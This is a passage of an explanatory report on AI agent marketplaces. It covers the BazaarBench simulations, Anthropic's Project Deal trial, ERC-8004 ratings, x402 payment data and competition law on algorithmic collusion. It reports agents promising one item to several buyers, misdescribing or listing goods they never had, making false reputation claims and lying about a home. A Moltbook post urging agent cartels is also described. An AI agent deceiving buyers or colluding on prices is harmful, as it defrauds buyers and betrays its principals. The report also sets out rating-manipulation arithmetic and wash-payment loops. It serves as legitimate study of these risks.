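Wang and colleagues also track how far each failure gets. For example, a failure is at the first stage when the agent considers, in its recorded reasoning, calling the phone "like new" to raise its price. It reaches the second stage when the agent submits a listing with that description, and the third when the platform publishes it. It reaches the fourth when a buyer responds, perhaps with an offer of $200, and the fifth when the sale goes through.

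The stages separate bad ideas that lead to bad sales from those that don't. For example, agents made false claims about their reputations in all three base markets, but no other agent ever relied on one. The last stage is less informative for double promises, because a double promise reaches it whether both sales go through or either one collapses. In the base markets, 350 of the 353 double promises that took effect reached the last stage.

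### One item, several buyers

All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, and all five did so more often under deadline pressure. The table also gives affected sales as a share of all sales that the tested sellers agreed to. A sale is affected if it was completed even though the seller didn't have the item by then or had overstated its condition.

| Tested model | Double promises, ordinary | Double promises, deadline | Affected sales, ordinary | Affected sales, adversarial |
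|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 30 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 15 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 37 | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 12 | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 13 | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 71 | 107 | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Part of the increase in double promises under deadline pressure came from extra trade, because the tested sellers agreed to 1,084 sales instead of 916. Double promises per 100 agreed sales rose less sharply than the total, from 7.8 to 9.9. The share of affected sales did not rise under deadlines (it was 13.8%).

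In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent under ordinary instructions had one Galaxy tablet to sell. It promised the tablet to one buyer for $27, then offered it as a backup to a second buyer, who accepted. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", but it confirmed both sales.

When agents had only honest instructions, the main problem was double selling. Of the 141 affected sales, 126 involved an item the seller had already sold to someone else, 13 involved an item the seller had never had, and two involved an overstated condition. Adversarial instructions raised the last two numbers to 73 and 171.

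That increase came almost entirely from three models. GPT-5.4 made four attempts to list unowned or overstated goods under ordinary instructions and 746 under adversarial ones, and in 649 of these its recorded reasoning had considered the problem. GPT-5.5 made five such attempts when told to cheat and 12 when told to be honest, so it seems to have mostly followed the honesty rules when they conflicted with orders to cheat. GPT-5.4-mini's count did not rise either, with 22 unowned items listed under each set of instructions, but this is less reassuring because its recorded reasoning never discussed whether the seller owned them.

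### No automatic reservation

BazaarBench does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the agent has to keep track of its own promises. Wang and colleagues chose this design because people on real second-hand sites can arrange sales through messages. The agent can see its accepted offers and scheduled meetings, but no field marks an item as promised or sold.

One GPT-5.4-mini agent relisted a phone charger that it had already sold. It accepted offers from three buyers on the new listing, then made counter-offers to three more and scheduled a meeting with the third buyer whose offer it had accepted. The platform later recorded all three accepted sales as complete. Under ordinary instructions, the tested agents saw several accepted deals on one listing in only 207 of about 19,000 views of the market. In 34 of those cases, the agent accepted or countered another offer.

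A platform that locked each item after the first accepted offer would prevent many of these failures, so the counts don't apply to a site with such a lock. They are more relevant to an open market, where a lock on one site doesn't stop a sale on another.

### What "completed" means

The platform marked a sale as completed when both agents confirmed it, and nobody checked that the item had changed hands. A buyer's agent could inspect the item at a meeting first, but the inspection tool only returned the condition stored with the listing, so a phone that the seller had sold a week earlier could still pass.

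Wang and colleagues identified 1,422 completed sales in which the buyer had inspected an item that was missing or worse than advertised. In 1,407 of them, the inspection result matched the listing. The simulator also logged 2,319 warnings about missing stock but didn't show them to buyers. When an inspection did reveal a problem, the buyers' agents usually acted on it. In 38 sales under adversarial instructions, the inspection showed a worse condition than advertised, and the buyers' agents cancelled 31 of them.

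The completion rate was 86% under ordinary instructions and 83% under adversarial ones, so an operator who tracked only this figure would have seen little change, even though the share of affected sales doubled.

To estimate how much depends on the inspection tool, Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had then refused. The completion rate fell to 70% under ordinary instructions and 56% under adversarial ones. Of the sales by adversarial sellers, only 1.2% went through with an overstated item or one the seller never had. All of these were postal sales, in which the buyer can't inspect the item first.

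The figure of 33.4% therefore overstates how many buyers would lose money in face-to-face sales, where a person would notice that there was no phone. It is a better guide to what could happen if nobody looks at the goods before the payment becomes final.

Earnings depend on the same assumption. The average tested agent earned about $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under adversarial ones, and most of the increase came from selling goods the seller never had. With perfect inspection, the averages were $17.65 and $18.18, so cheating barely raised earnings. Wang and colleagues left out sales in which an item's recorded cost was more than ten times its price. Without that rule, the difference between the $20 and $33 averages could easily be due to chance.

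### How reliable the labels are

A script identified the double promises and affected sales from stock and transaction records, so these results don't depend on interpreting conversations. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the failures that do depend on wording, which were early confirmations, false reputation claims and messages that breached privacy or payment rules. Privacy and payment breaches were the most common failure, with about 1,000 attempts under ordinary instructions. GPT-5 labelled 642 of these, and the rest were photos that an agent had sent without choosing the privacy option.

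Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 sampled judgments by GPT-5, which served as the judge. In at least six of the 12 disagreements, GPT-5 had missed a failure or placed it at too early a stage, so it may undercount failures somewhat. A bigger weakness is that GPT-5 was given information about which model it was assessing and under which instructions. OpenAI made the judge and four of the five tested models. This doesn't show that the labels are biased, but nobody has repeated the labelling with the model and instructions hidden.

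Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once. When Wang and colleagues repeated individual decisions with identical inputs, 4% to 8% of the actions changed, and such changes could add up over seven days. This variation probably doesn't explain the large effect of the adversarial instructions, since the share of affected sales rose in all three base markets, but it may explain the smaller differences between models under ordinary instructions.

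### A trial with real belongings

Project Deal took place in December 2025 at Anthropic's San Francisco office with 69 employees, who each received $100 to spend. Claude, the company's model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without asking the employees for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

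Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market's deals would be carried out, and the employees didn't know which market it was until they had answered a survey about all four. It was an all-Opus market, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

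Some problems came from gaps in the interviews. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed to have just moved into a new home. That lie was harmless, but a made-up detail about a phone's battery would harm the buyer.

Anthropic reports no items promised twice or misdescribed, but it doesn't describe a systematic check for either problem. The sellers were also colleagues who knew they would meet the buyers. The trial is therefore weak evidence that trade would stay honest among strangers.

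### What a stronger agent was worth

The participants had the same goods and instructions in every market, so the mixed markets show what changes when a person gets a different model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial.

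The clearest example is a broken folding bike that the same person sold to the same buyer in two of the markets, for $38 through a Haiku agent and $65 through an Opus agent. An Opus agent also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for it and sold it for $35.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 from the comparison of identical items, perhaps because the two groups of buyers bought different things, so it needs more careful interpretation. The estimates for identical items also have limitations. They cover only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

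Asking an agent to bargain hard made little measurable difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for that, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. However, participants chose their own agents' styles, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways. Instructions did matter in the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues.

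Agents' results also depend on what they know about each other. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had two copies of the same model bargain over one item and scored the result:

score = 4 × (buyer's value − price) × (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's value − seller's cost)²

A negotiation scores 1 if the agents split the gain from the trade evenly and 0 if they fail to agree. If a phone is worth $150 to its seller and $200 to its buyer, a price of $175 scores 1 and a price of $195 scores 0.36. Telling the agents each other's exact price limits, rather than only that a profitable price existed, raised the average score of GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut that of Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17.

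A buyer's agent needs the buyer's price limit, and the effect of revealing that limit may depend on which models are bargaining. The buyer sees only the final price, so they can't tell whether the agent revealed the limit.

### Whether the principals noticed

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with individual deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out.

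That is a little stronger than the evidence, because opposite complaints cancel out when ratings on a two-sided scale are averaged. If one end of the scale meant the deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, a person whose Haiku agent overpaid for a lamp and sold a bike for too little would give one high and one low rating, averaging near 4.

The survey also asked people to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. This split could be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus. The result is still striking because participants could compare all four outcomes, while an ordinary customer would see only one.

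Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, who had volunteered and were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. It also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the stronger one gets better deals. The blogger dgallitelli, who read the technical appendix, adds that the company did not register its analysis in advance or release the data. However, Zhu and colleagues had found in 2025 that larger models tend to negotiate better, so the direction of the price effect is not surprising. There is less outside evidence for the survey result.

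### Two ways for a loss to stay hidden

The affected sales in BazaarBench broke a rule, and Wang and colleagues could find them because the simulator kept the history of every item. A real second-hand site has no such history and would usually learn of the problem from a buyer who had paid for a phone and not received it.

Even then, the transaction record wouldn't show whether the agent had lost track of its stock, hurried to meet a target or obeyed a principal who told it to cheat. To find out, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and, if possible, its recorded reasoning. These aren't in the marketplace's records, but the agent's provider may hold them.

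In Project Deal, by contrast, the person who got $38 for the bike had no rule violation to report. The agent had followed its instructions and accepted a genuine offer, so the seller couldn't have detected the loss even from a complete log of the negotiation. The loss is visible only in comparison with the $65 sale, which can be made because Anthropic ran the same market several times. Providers could run similar tests and publish how their agents compare, although the provider of a weak agent has little reason to.

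## What records of deployed agent markets show

Anthropic ran its trial among colleagues for a week. The largest public records of trade between agents whose owners don't know each other are on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and that are hard to alter. Most of these records come from the ERC-8004 registries and the x402 payment protocol, both described earlier.

### Registering and rating an agent

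*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three shared registries, for identities, ratings and checks of finished work. The identity and ratings registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two cheaper blockchains, Base and BNB Smart Chain, a few days later.

Suppose the provider of the specialist agent in the phone example wants strangers' assistants to find the agent. The provider pays a small fee, and the identity registry creates a numbered token that belongs to the provider's account. The provider can sell this token, and since ratings refer to its number, the new owner would apparently get the old ratings too.

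The provider also publishes a registration file and stores the file's address in the token. The file names the agent, describes what it does and lists its services, for example by linking to its Agent Card. The registry shows which file belongs to which token, but it can't guarantee that the services work or are honest, as Ethereum's early draft of the standard notes.

After a job, the client can post a rating, which consists of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to details such as proof of payment. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from accounts that the owner has authorised to manage it. Anyone else can rate the agent, even without having hired it. Under the early draft, the agent had to authorise each reviewer first. This rule would have let agents keep out critics and, according to the draft, would only partly have prevented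 fake ratings.

The third registry would record checks of finished work. An agent would name a validator and supply the inputs and outputs of a job, and the validator would post a score from 0 to 100. The validator could repeat the work or check a cryptographic proof that the agent had run a certain program. Both methods suit computations, but if the job were to deliver a phone, someone would have to confirm that the parcel arrived. The draft allows for "trusted judges". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working validation registry on the three blockchains by May 13, 2026.

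### Many identities, few services

The same study covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to that date.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row is roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 agents. The study's abstract calls their services live, but the measurement only established that the file lists a service, so fewer may work.

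Registering an agent is cheap, and many owners did it in bulk. On Ethereum, 2.6% of the registration transactions created 48% of the identities. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have a proper file, but the files are repetitive. Among agents with a usable description, 91% advertise trading and 85% use one of two text templates.

A large holding of identities doesn't always mean that one operator runs many agents. One account on Base, associated with the Nookplot platform, received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. It is also legitimate to reserve an identity before an agent is ready, but the registry doesn't distinguish a reserved name from a working business.

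In a separate analysis of Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David similarly found that 95% of identities had no reviewer by June 9, 2026, and only about 0.5% had more than one. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and few from registered agents. OB-David takes this as a sign that people still drive the system, but software can control ordinary accounts too. A reader of the analysis pointed out that agents may also work together without recording anything on Ethereum.

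### What it costs to change a rating

Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating from the day after the registry opened. The reviewer scored the agent 80 and commented, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The rating includes no mention of a task or payment.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had made a payment of the kind x402 uses during the study period. Some of the others may have paid in another way, such as by card, but the registry would not show it.

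An average of the ratings also has no clear meaning, because some reviewers score out of 5, others score out of 100, and 730 ratings on Base seem to record an agent's revenue.

It is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target, t, if its value is

(n + 1) × t − n × m

For example, an agent with nine ratings that average 80 needs one rating of 180 to reach 90. The registry accepts numbers far larger than that. If it capped ratings at 100, the agent would need

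n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t) = 9 × 10 ÷ 10 = 9

ratings of 100 instead. On Base, where the median cost of posting a rating is $0.0027, nine would cost less than three cents. The median cost is $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Most agents have so few ratings that, even with a cap, the median agent needs only one more to reach an average of 90.

The study compares the cost of a rating on Base with the payments agents there had received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times that cost. This ratio overstates the return on cheating, because a fake rating doesn't give the fraudster everything the agent has earned. The low median also suggests that there was little to steal from most agents.

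These attacks work when a buyer's agent averages every rating. The standard warns against this and leaves others to decide which reviewers to trust, but the study found no established system for making that decision.

### Reviewers with a common funder

An account normally needs the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating, so someone has to fund it first. The study looked up which account had first funded each reviewer, which had first funded that account, and so on. It flagged reviewers as Sybil identities if their funding led back to the same account.

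| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentage for BNB Smart Chain represents only 45 accounts, but they wrote nearly all the ratings there.

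Accounts can share a funder without being controlled by the same person. If two strangers bought their first currency from the same exchange, their accounts could both trace back to the exchange's account. The study excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but its description of the rule doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives new users a small starting balance would create the same link. The method can also miss fraud when an operator funds each account from a different source.

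The reviewers' behaviour provides some independent evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers linked by one funder posted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. The funding rule alone would have missed this group because it excludes smart contracts.

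These patterns are hard to explain as independent opinions, but they aren't all self-promotion. Nearly 3,000 agents, most of them on Base, had both flagged and unflagged ratings. The flagged ratings raised these agents' averages by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. A company that automatically tests agents from 20 accounts could produce the pattern on BNB Smart Chain without meaning to deceive anyone, though its ratings would still represent one opinion, not 20.

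The Sybil sellers in Agent Bazaar cost simulated buyers money, but the study of ERC-8004 didn't investigate whether flagged ratings had led to any real losses.

### Paying for a web request

Suppose the specialist agent needs recent prices of used phones, and a data company charges one cent per request. When the agent requests the data, the company's server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and where to send the money. The agent signs an authorisation that specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount and a time limit. It also includes a single-use number, so nobody can charge the agent twice with the same authorisation. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.

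A third company, called a facilitator, checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain. One cent then moves from the agent's wallet, its account on the blockchain, to the seller's. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital currency whose value follows the dollar. The facilitator pays the blockchain's fee.

The blockchain doesn't record delivery of the data, which is a separate step. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found developers' reports of software that did the work even though settlement had failed or never happened. In another case, a server rejected a valid payment.

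Nothing in a settlement marks it as an x402 payment either, so *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted USDC payments that used this type of authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators. It found 136.7 million such payments on Base between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. Including payments through other senders would have increased the number by less than 3% but raised the value to $772 million.

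### One operator with two wallets

A count of settlements can grow without any trade. Suppose an operator owns two wallets, A and B, and puts $10 in A. The operator makes 1,000 payments of one cent from A to B, supposedly for data, then returns the $10 to A in one ordinary transfer, not an x402 payment. After 100 of these loops, the blockchain shows 100,000 purchases worth $1,000, but the operator still has the original $10, minus the fees on the return transfers.

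The purchases are nearly free for the operator because the facilitator pays the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that these fees average about a quarter of a cent per payment, or roughly $260 in this example. The loop would also produce real proofs of payment that the operator could attach to fake ratings.

Ling and colleagues classify payments by what they can prove from the blockchain about where the money goes. They would call the payments from A to B fictitious if all the money stayed between the two wallets. If B also sent a few cents to an outsider, they would call the payments internal, provided they could still link A and B. If the operator instead withdrew the money from B through an exchange and refilled A from another exchange account, the trail would end at the exchange, and the payments could look like purchases from a stranger.

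### How much of the trade was independent

The results for Base show how much the count and the value can differ.

| Type of payment | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: to the same wallet or within a closed loop | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal: within a group of linked wallets | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: outside any identified group | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

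In almost all the fictitious payments, a wallet pays itself. Three wallets made 27 million of these payments over about two weeks in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

To identify internal payments, Ling and colleagues looked for wallets with the same funder or with unusually similar addresses. Unlike the study of reviewers, their study explicitly avoids linking people just because they used the same exchange. In the largest group, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the funder.

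Some groups are identified by shared funding alone. If Ling and colleagues treat the members of all these groups as independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85% to 72%.

Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million over the 280 days, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The higher figure includes everything that isn't provably fictitious, so it counts all $7.4 million of internal payments. The lower figure covers unattributed payments to services in a public catalogue run by Coinbase. It may not be a true lower bound, since some of these buyers and sellers could have links that the researchers didn't find. It also leaves out legitimate sellers that aren't in the catalogue.

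The catalogue looks much bigger than the business behind it. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever received $10 or more. Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, and 474 returned a working request for payment.

### Why internal payments need not be fraud

A company that sells prepaid access to its agents could produce the same loop as the operator with two wallets. Suppose a customer pays the company $50 by card. The company moves $50 in USDC from its own funds into a wallet for the customer's agent. The agent spends the money on the company's data service, one cent at a time, and the company moves the proceeds back to its main wallet. The blockchain shows the money leaving the company and returning to it, but not the card payment or the data the customer received.

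Ling and colleagues allow for this possibility and make no claim about the operators' intent. They compare internal payments to entries in a payment company's own books, which may reflect real business but don't count as sales by independent shops. They regard the return of money to its funder as a deliberate extra step that normal payments don't need, but the prepaid service shows that this step can have an ordinary reason. If all the money stayed inside the service's wallets, its payments would even meet the definition of fictitious.

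This objection hardly affects the fictitious total, because about 95% of those payments went from a wallet to itself and so can't have been purchases from someone else, though they may have been tests or stunts.

Operators have reasons to inflate the number of payments. Public websites rank services by it, and some digital tokens are marketed using payment activity. In January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each settlement, and the number of payments then had its largest sustained fall of the period. The fall is consistent with many payments being worth making only while settlement was free, although some large operators were also winding down at about that time.

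Wallets that paid services in the catalogue mostly did so in a daily rhythm, as people would, but most wallets in the linked groups paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. Ling and colleagues treat this timing difference as supporting evidence only, since a legitimate agent can work all night. A minority of wallets in the linked groups showed a strong daily rhythm, so some internal payments may reflect the needs of real customers.

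### Newer and larger counts

In data collected on August 3, 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 blockchains, with 527,270 ratings. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had 11% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

These figures can't be compared directly with those from May. The earlier study read the entries from the blockchains, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry service. The number of identities on Base apparently fell from 50,985 to 40,591, and the number of ratings on BNB Smart Chain from 29,444 to 11,705. Ratings stay on the blockchain even if their authors withdraw them, so different counting rules must explain at least part of the decline. The apparent growth on BNB Smart Chain, from 90,145 identities to 238,206, is therefore also uncertain.

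Jin and colleagues also found 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049. That is about 388,000 a day, compared with 145,500 a day between January and June in Ling and colleagues' data. The average payment was 5.5 cents, compared with 32 cents over the whole earlier period. The two studies used different lists of facilitators, which may explain some of the difference.

Jin and colleagues describe an active market with about five sellers for every buyer. They count each recipient address as a seller and didn't remove payments between wallets with the same owner, so an operator that opened five receiving wallets for every paying one would produce the same ratio. Ling and colleagues' data had about four paying wallets for every recipient, so the pattern has either changed or depends on which operators are active. The newer count shows that more payments went through, but not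 that more independent parties were trading.

Jin and colleagues also examined 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other software. Nearly three-quarters had sent at least one transaction in 2026. About half of the transactions were of an unknown type, and nearly all the rest involved exchanging digital tokens, transferring them or giving permission to move them. This is little evidence of an economy in which agents buy phones and book hotels, although a blockchain would not record purchases paid for by card.

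### A call for cartels on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people can only read. *The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) describes a thread from February 5, 2026 titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels". In the first post, an agent argued that agents should organise to collude and predicted that five to ten large cartels would dominate the agent economy within six months. The post drew hundreds of comments, many about how to stop cartel members from defecting.

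People sign their agents up for Moltbook and can tell them what to write about. McCormick and White, who are barristers, therefore advise readers to treat the posts with some scepticism. They quote a cybersecurity lecturer who called the site "performance art". They offer no evidence about this thread, so a person may have requested the first post, or an agent may have written it without specific instructions.

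The thread contains a call for cartels but no evidence that one formed. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some models wrote about retaliation but never retaliated, so even a sincere post would be weak evidence of how an agent sets prices. The six months have passed, and none of the studies of ERC-8004 and x402 reports a cartel, though none looked for one.

### Looking for collusion in payment records

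An x402 settlement records the paying wallet, the receiving wallet, the amount and the time. To calculate a price index, an economist would also need to know what the buyer got and its competitive and monopoly prices. Two sellers that both charge one cent per request may be colluding, competing or selling different things. Small, round and identical prices are normal for services that charge by the request.

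It is also unclear who the sellers are. Two wallets that always charge the same price might belong to one company, which can't collude with itself. Many sellers can also receive their money through one account. On Base, 669 ratings included proof of an x402 payment, and 668 of these payments went to the same escrow account, so nobody could tell from them which agents had earned the money.

Bargaining usually happens outside the blockchain. If the phone purchase had used x402, the ledger would show the final payment of $185. It wouldn't show the offers the buyer's agent turned down, any messages between sellers' agents, or the instructions their owners had given them. A buyer who found every price too high and left wouldn't appear in the ledger.

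The records therefore neither prove nor rule out price collusion, and the lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance. The small amount of clearly independent trade on x402 suggests that collusion there would have earned little profit by mid-2026, but this could change quickly if real demand grew.

Researchers could learn more by collecting prices directly. An x402 server sends its price before payment, so a program could request prices from competing services every hour at little cost. Tran and Yu suggest forcing price cuts in real markets. The same program could record how rivals responded to those cuts, but it couldn't show why a rival's agent had responded.

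## How competition law treats collusion through software

Firms may generally charge what they like, and competition law mainly restricts how rivals arrive at their prices. Payment records showing two phone dealers charging far more than the competitive price therefore wouldn't prove that either had broken the law. Legislators wrote these rules for people who meet, call and write to each other.

### Agreement, concerted practice and parallel conduct

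In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar rule, known as the Chapter I prohibition.

Suppose two dealers sell the same phone for $200, and the competitive price is $150. They have an agreement if they have committed to each other to charge $200, whether in writing or with a nod. They have a concerted practice if one tells the other what it plans to charge next month and the other takes this into account when setting its own price, even if neither promises anything. Their conduct is independent and parallel if each watches the other's listings and decides for itself to keep its price at $200.

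| What the dealers did | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to $200 | Illegal, even without proof of harm | Illegal, even without proof of harm |
| Shared confidential price plans without a commitment | Illegal if a court infers an agreement on prices, or finds that the exchange itself unreasonably harmed competition | Usually illegal as a concerted practice |
| Watched each other's public prices | Legal | Legal |

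US law has no separate category for concerted practices. US courts judge most arrangements other than price fixing between rivals under the "rule of reason", examining their actual effect on competition.

The terms "tacit agreement" and "tacit collusion" can be confused. A US court can punish a tacit agreement, which is a commitment that nobody spelled out, but tacit collusion, as economists use the term, requires no commitment and is therefore usually legal.

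### People agree and software carries it out

The law is clearest when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives an example in *AI and collusion* (2026). Two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The CMA found in 2016 that they had colluded, and it calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal".

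Two phone dealers who agreed on a price of $200 and instructed their agents to use it would be in the same position. Their agreement would be hard to find because software that monitors and enforces it reduces the need for further contact. The only evidence might be one conversation and two sets of instructions.

### One pricing supplier for several rivals

Rivals can also coordinate through a company that serves all of them. In *Eturas*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in January 2016, that company ran a Lithuanian online booking system for travel agencies. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but doing so took extra technical steps.

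The court held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency knew about it. If an agency did know, a court could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. In the EU, a company can therefore be liable for staying silent about such a message, but only if it knew about it.

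The best-known American dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two products that used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections. The department also alleged that the software's "guardrails" tended to push rents up and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. It accused RealPage and the landlords of agreeing to share sensitive data and of agreeing to align their prices by using software designed to do so.

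RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from using other landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It also can't discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and a feature that accepts recommendations automatically must use limits that each landlord has set.

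The settlement binds RealPage but doesn't establish that its software was illegal, because the company admitted nothing and no court ruled on the facts. It also covers only the federal government's claims against RealPage. Some landlords settled separately. In June 2026, for example, a judge approved LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

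Under the settlement, RealPage can still use rivals' public asking rents. Common Dreams quoted Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a "sham" because he thinks fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025, reproduced by FindLaw), hotel guests claimed that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software from Cendyn, and that room prices had then risen. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025.

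The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another to follow the software's recommendations. They also didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. That left a set of separate licences, which the hotels had taken out over about a decade. The court reasoned that a hotel that buys advice has as much reason as before to undercut its rivals, even if they buy the same advice. It compared the software to a market-research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might then all charge extra for a late check-out, but they would still be competing.

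US antitrust agencies had argued for a wider rule. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust implications of algorithmic pricing* (2025), they maintained that using a shared algorithm can violate Section 1 even if it only supplies starting prices and each firm sets its own final price. They also argued that signing up with a common supplier could count as accepting an invitation to act together. The hotel guests cited an older case in which car dealers had circulated a non-binding price list. The Ninth Circuit replied that the list was illegal because the dealers had agreed on it, but that the court had no agreement between the hotels to consider.

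The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The Supreme Court's refusal sets no national precedent, so other appeals courts could still disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

The ruling is also narrower than it looks. Under *Gibson*, twenty phone dealers who independently bought agents running on the same model probably wouldn't violate Section 1 by doing that alone, even if prices rose. But the court noted that its analysis might change if the supplier shared confidential data between rivals, which is what the government alleged against RealPage. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. That question matters more for agents than for the hotels'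 software, because many agents set prices instead of recommending them. But an owner who can overrule the agent at any time may not have given it binding control.

### What California changed

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to cover any "common pricing algorithm". The term roughly means software or other technology that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Two dealers whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's listings might fit that definition, although the legislature was mainly thinking of shared pricing services.

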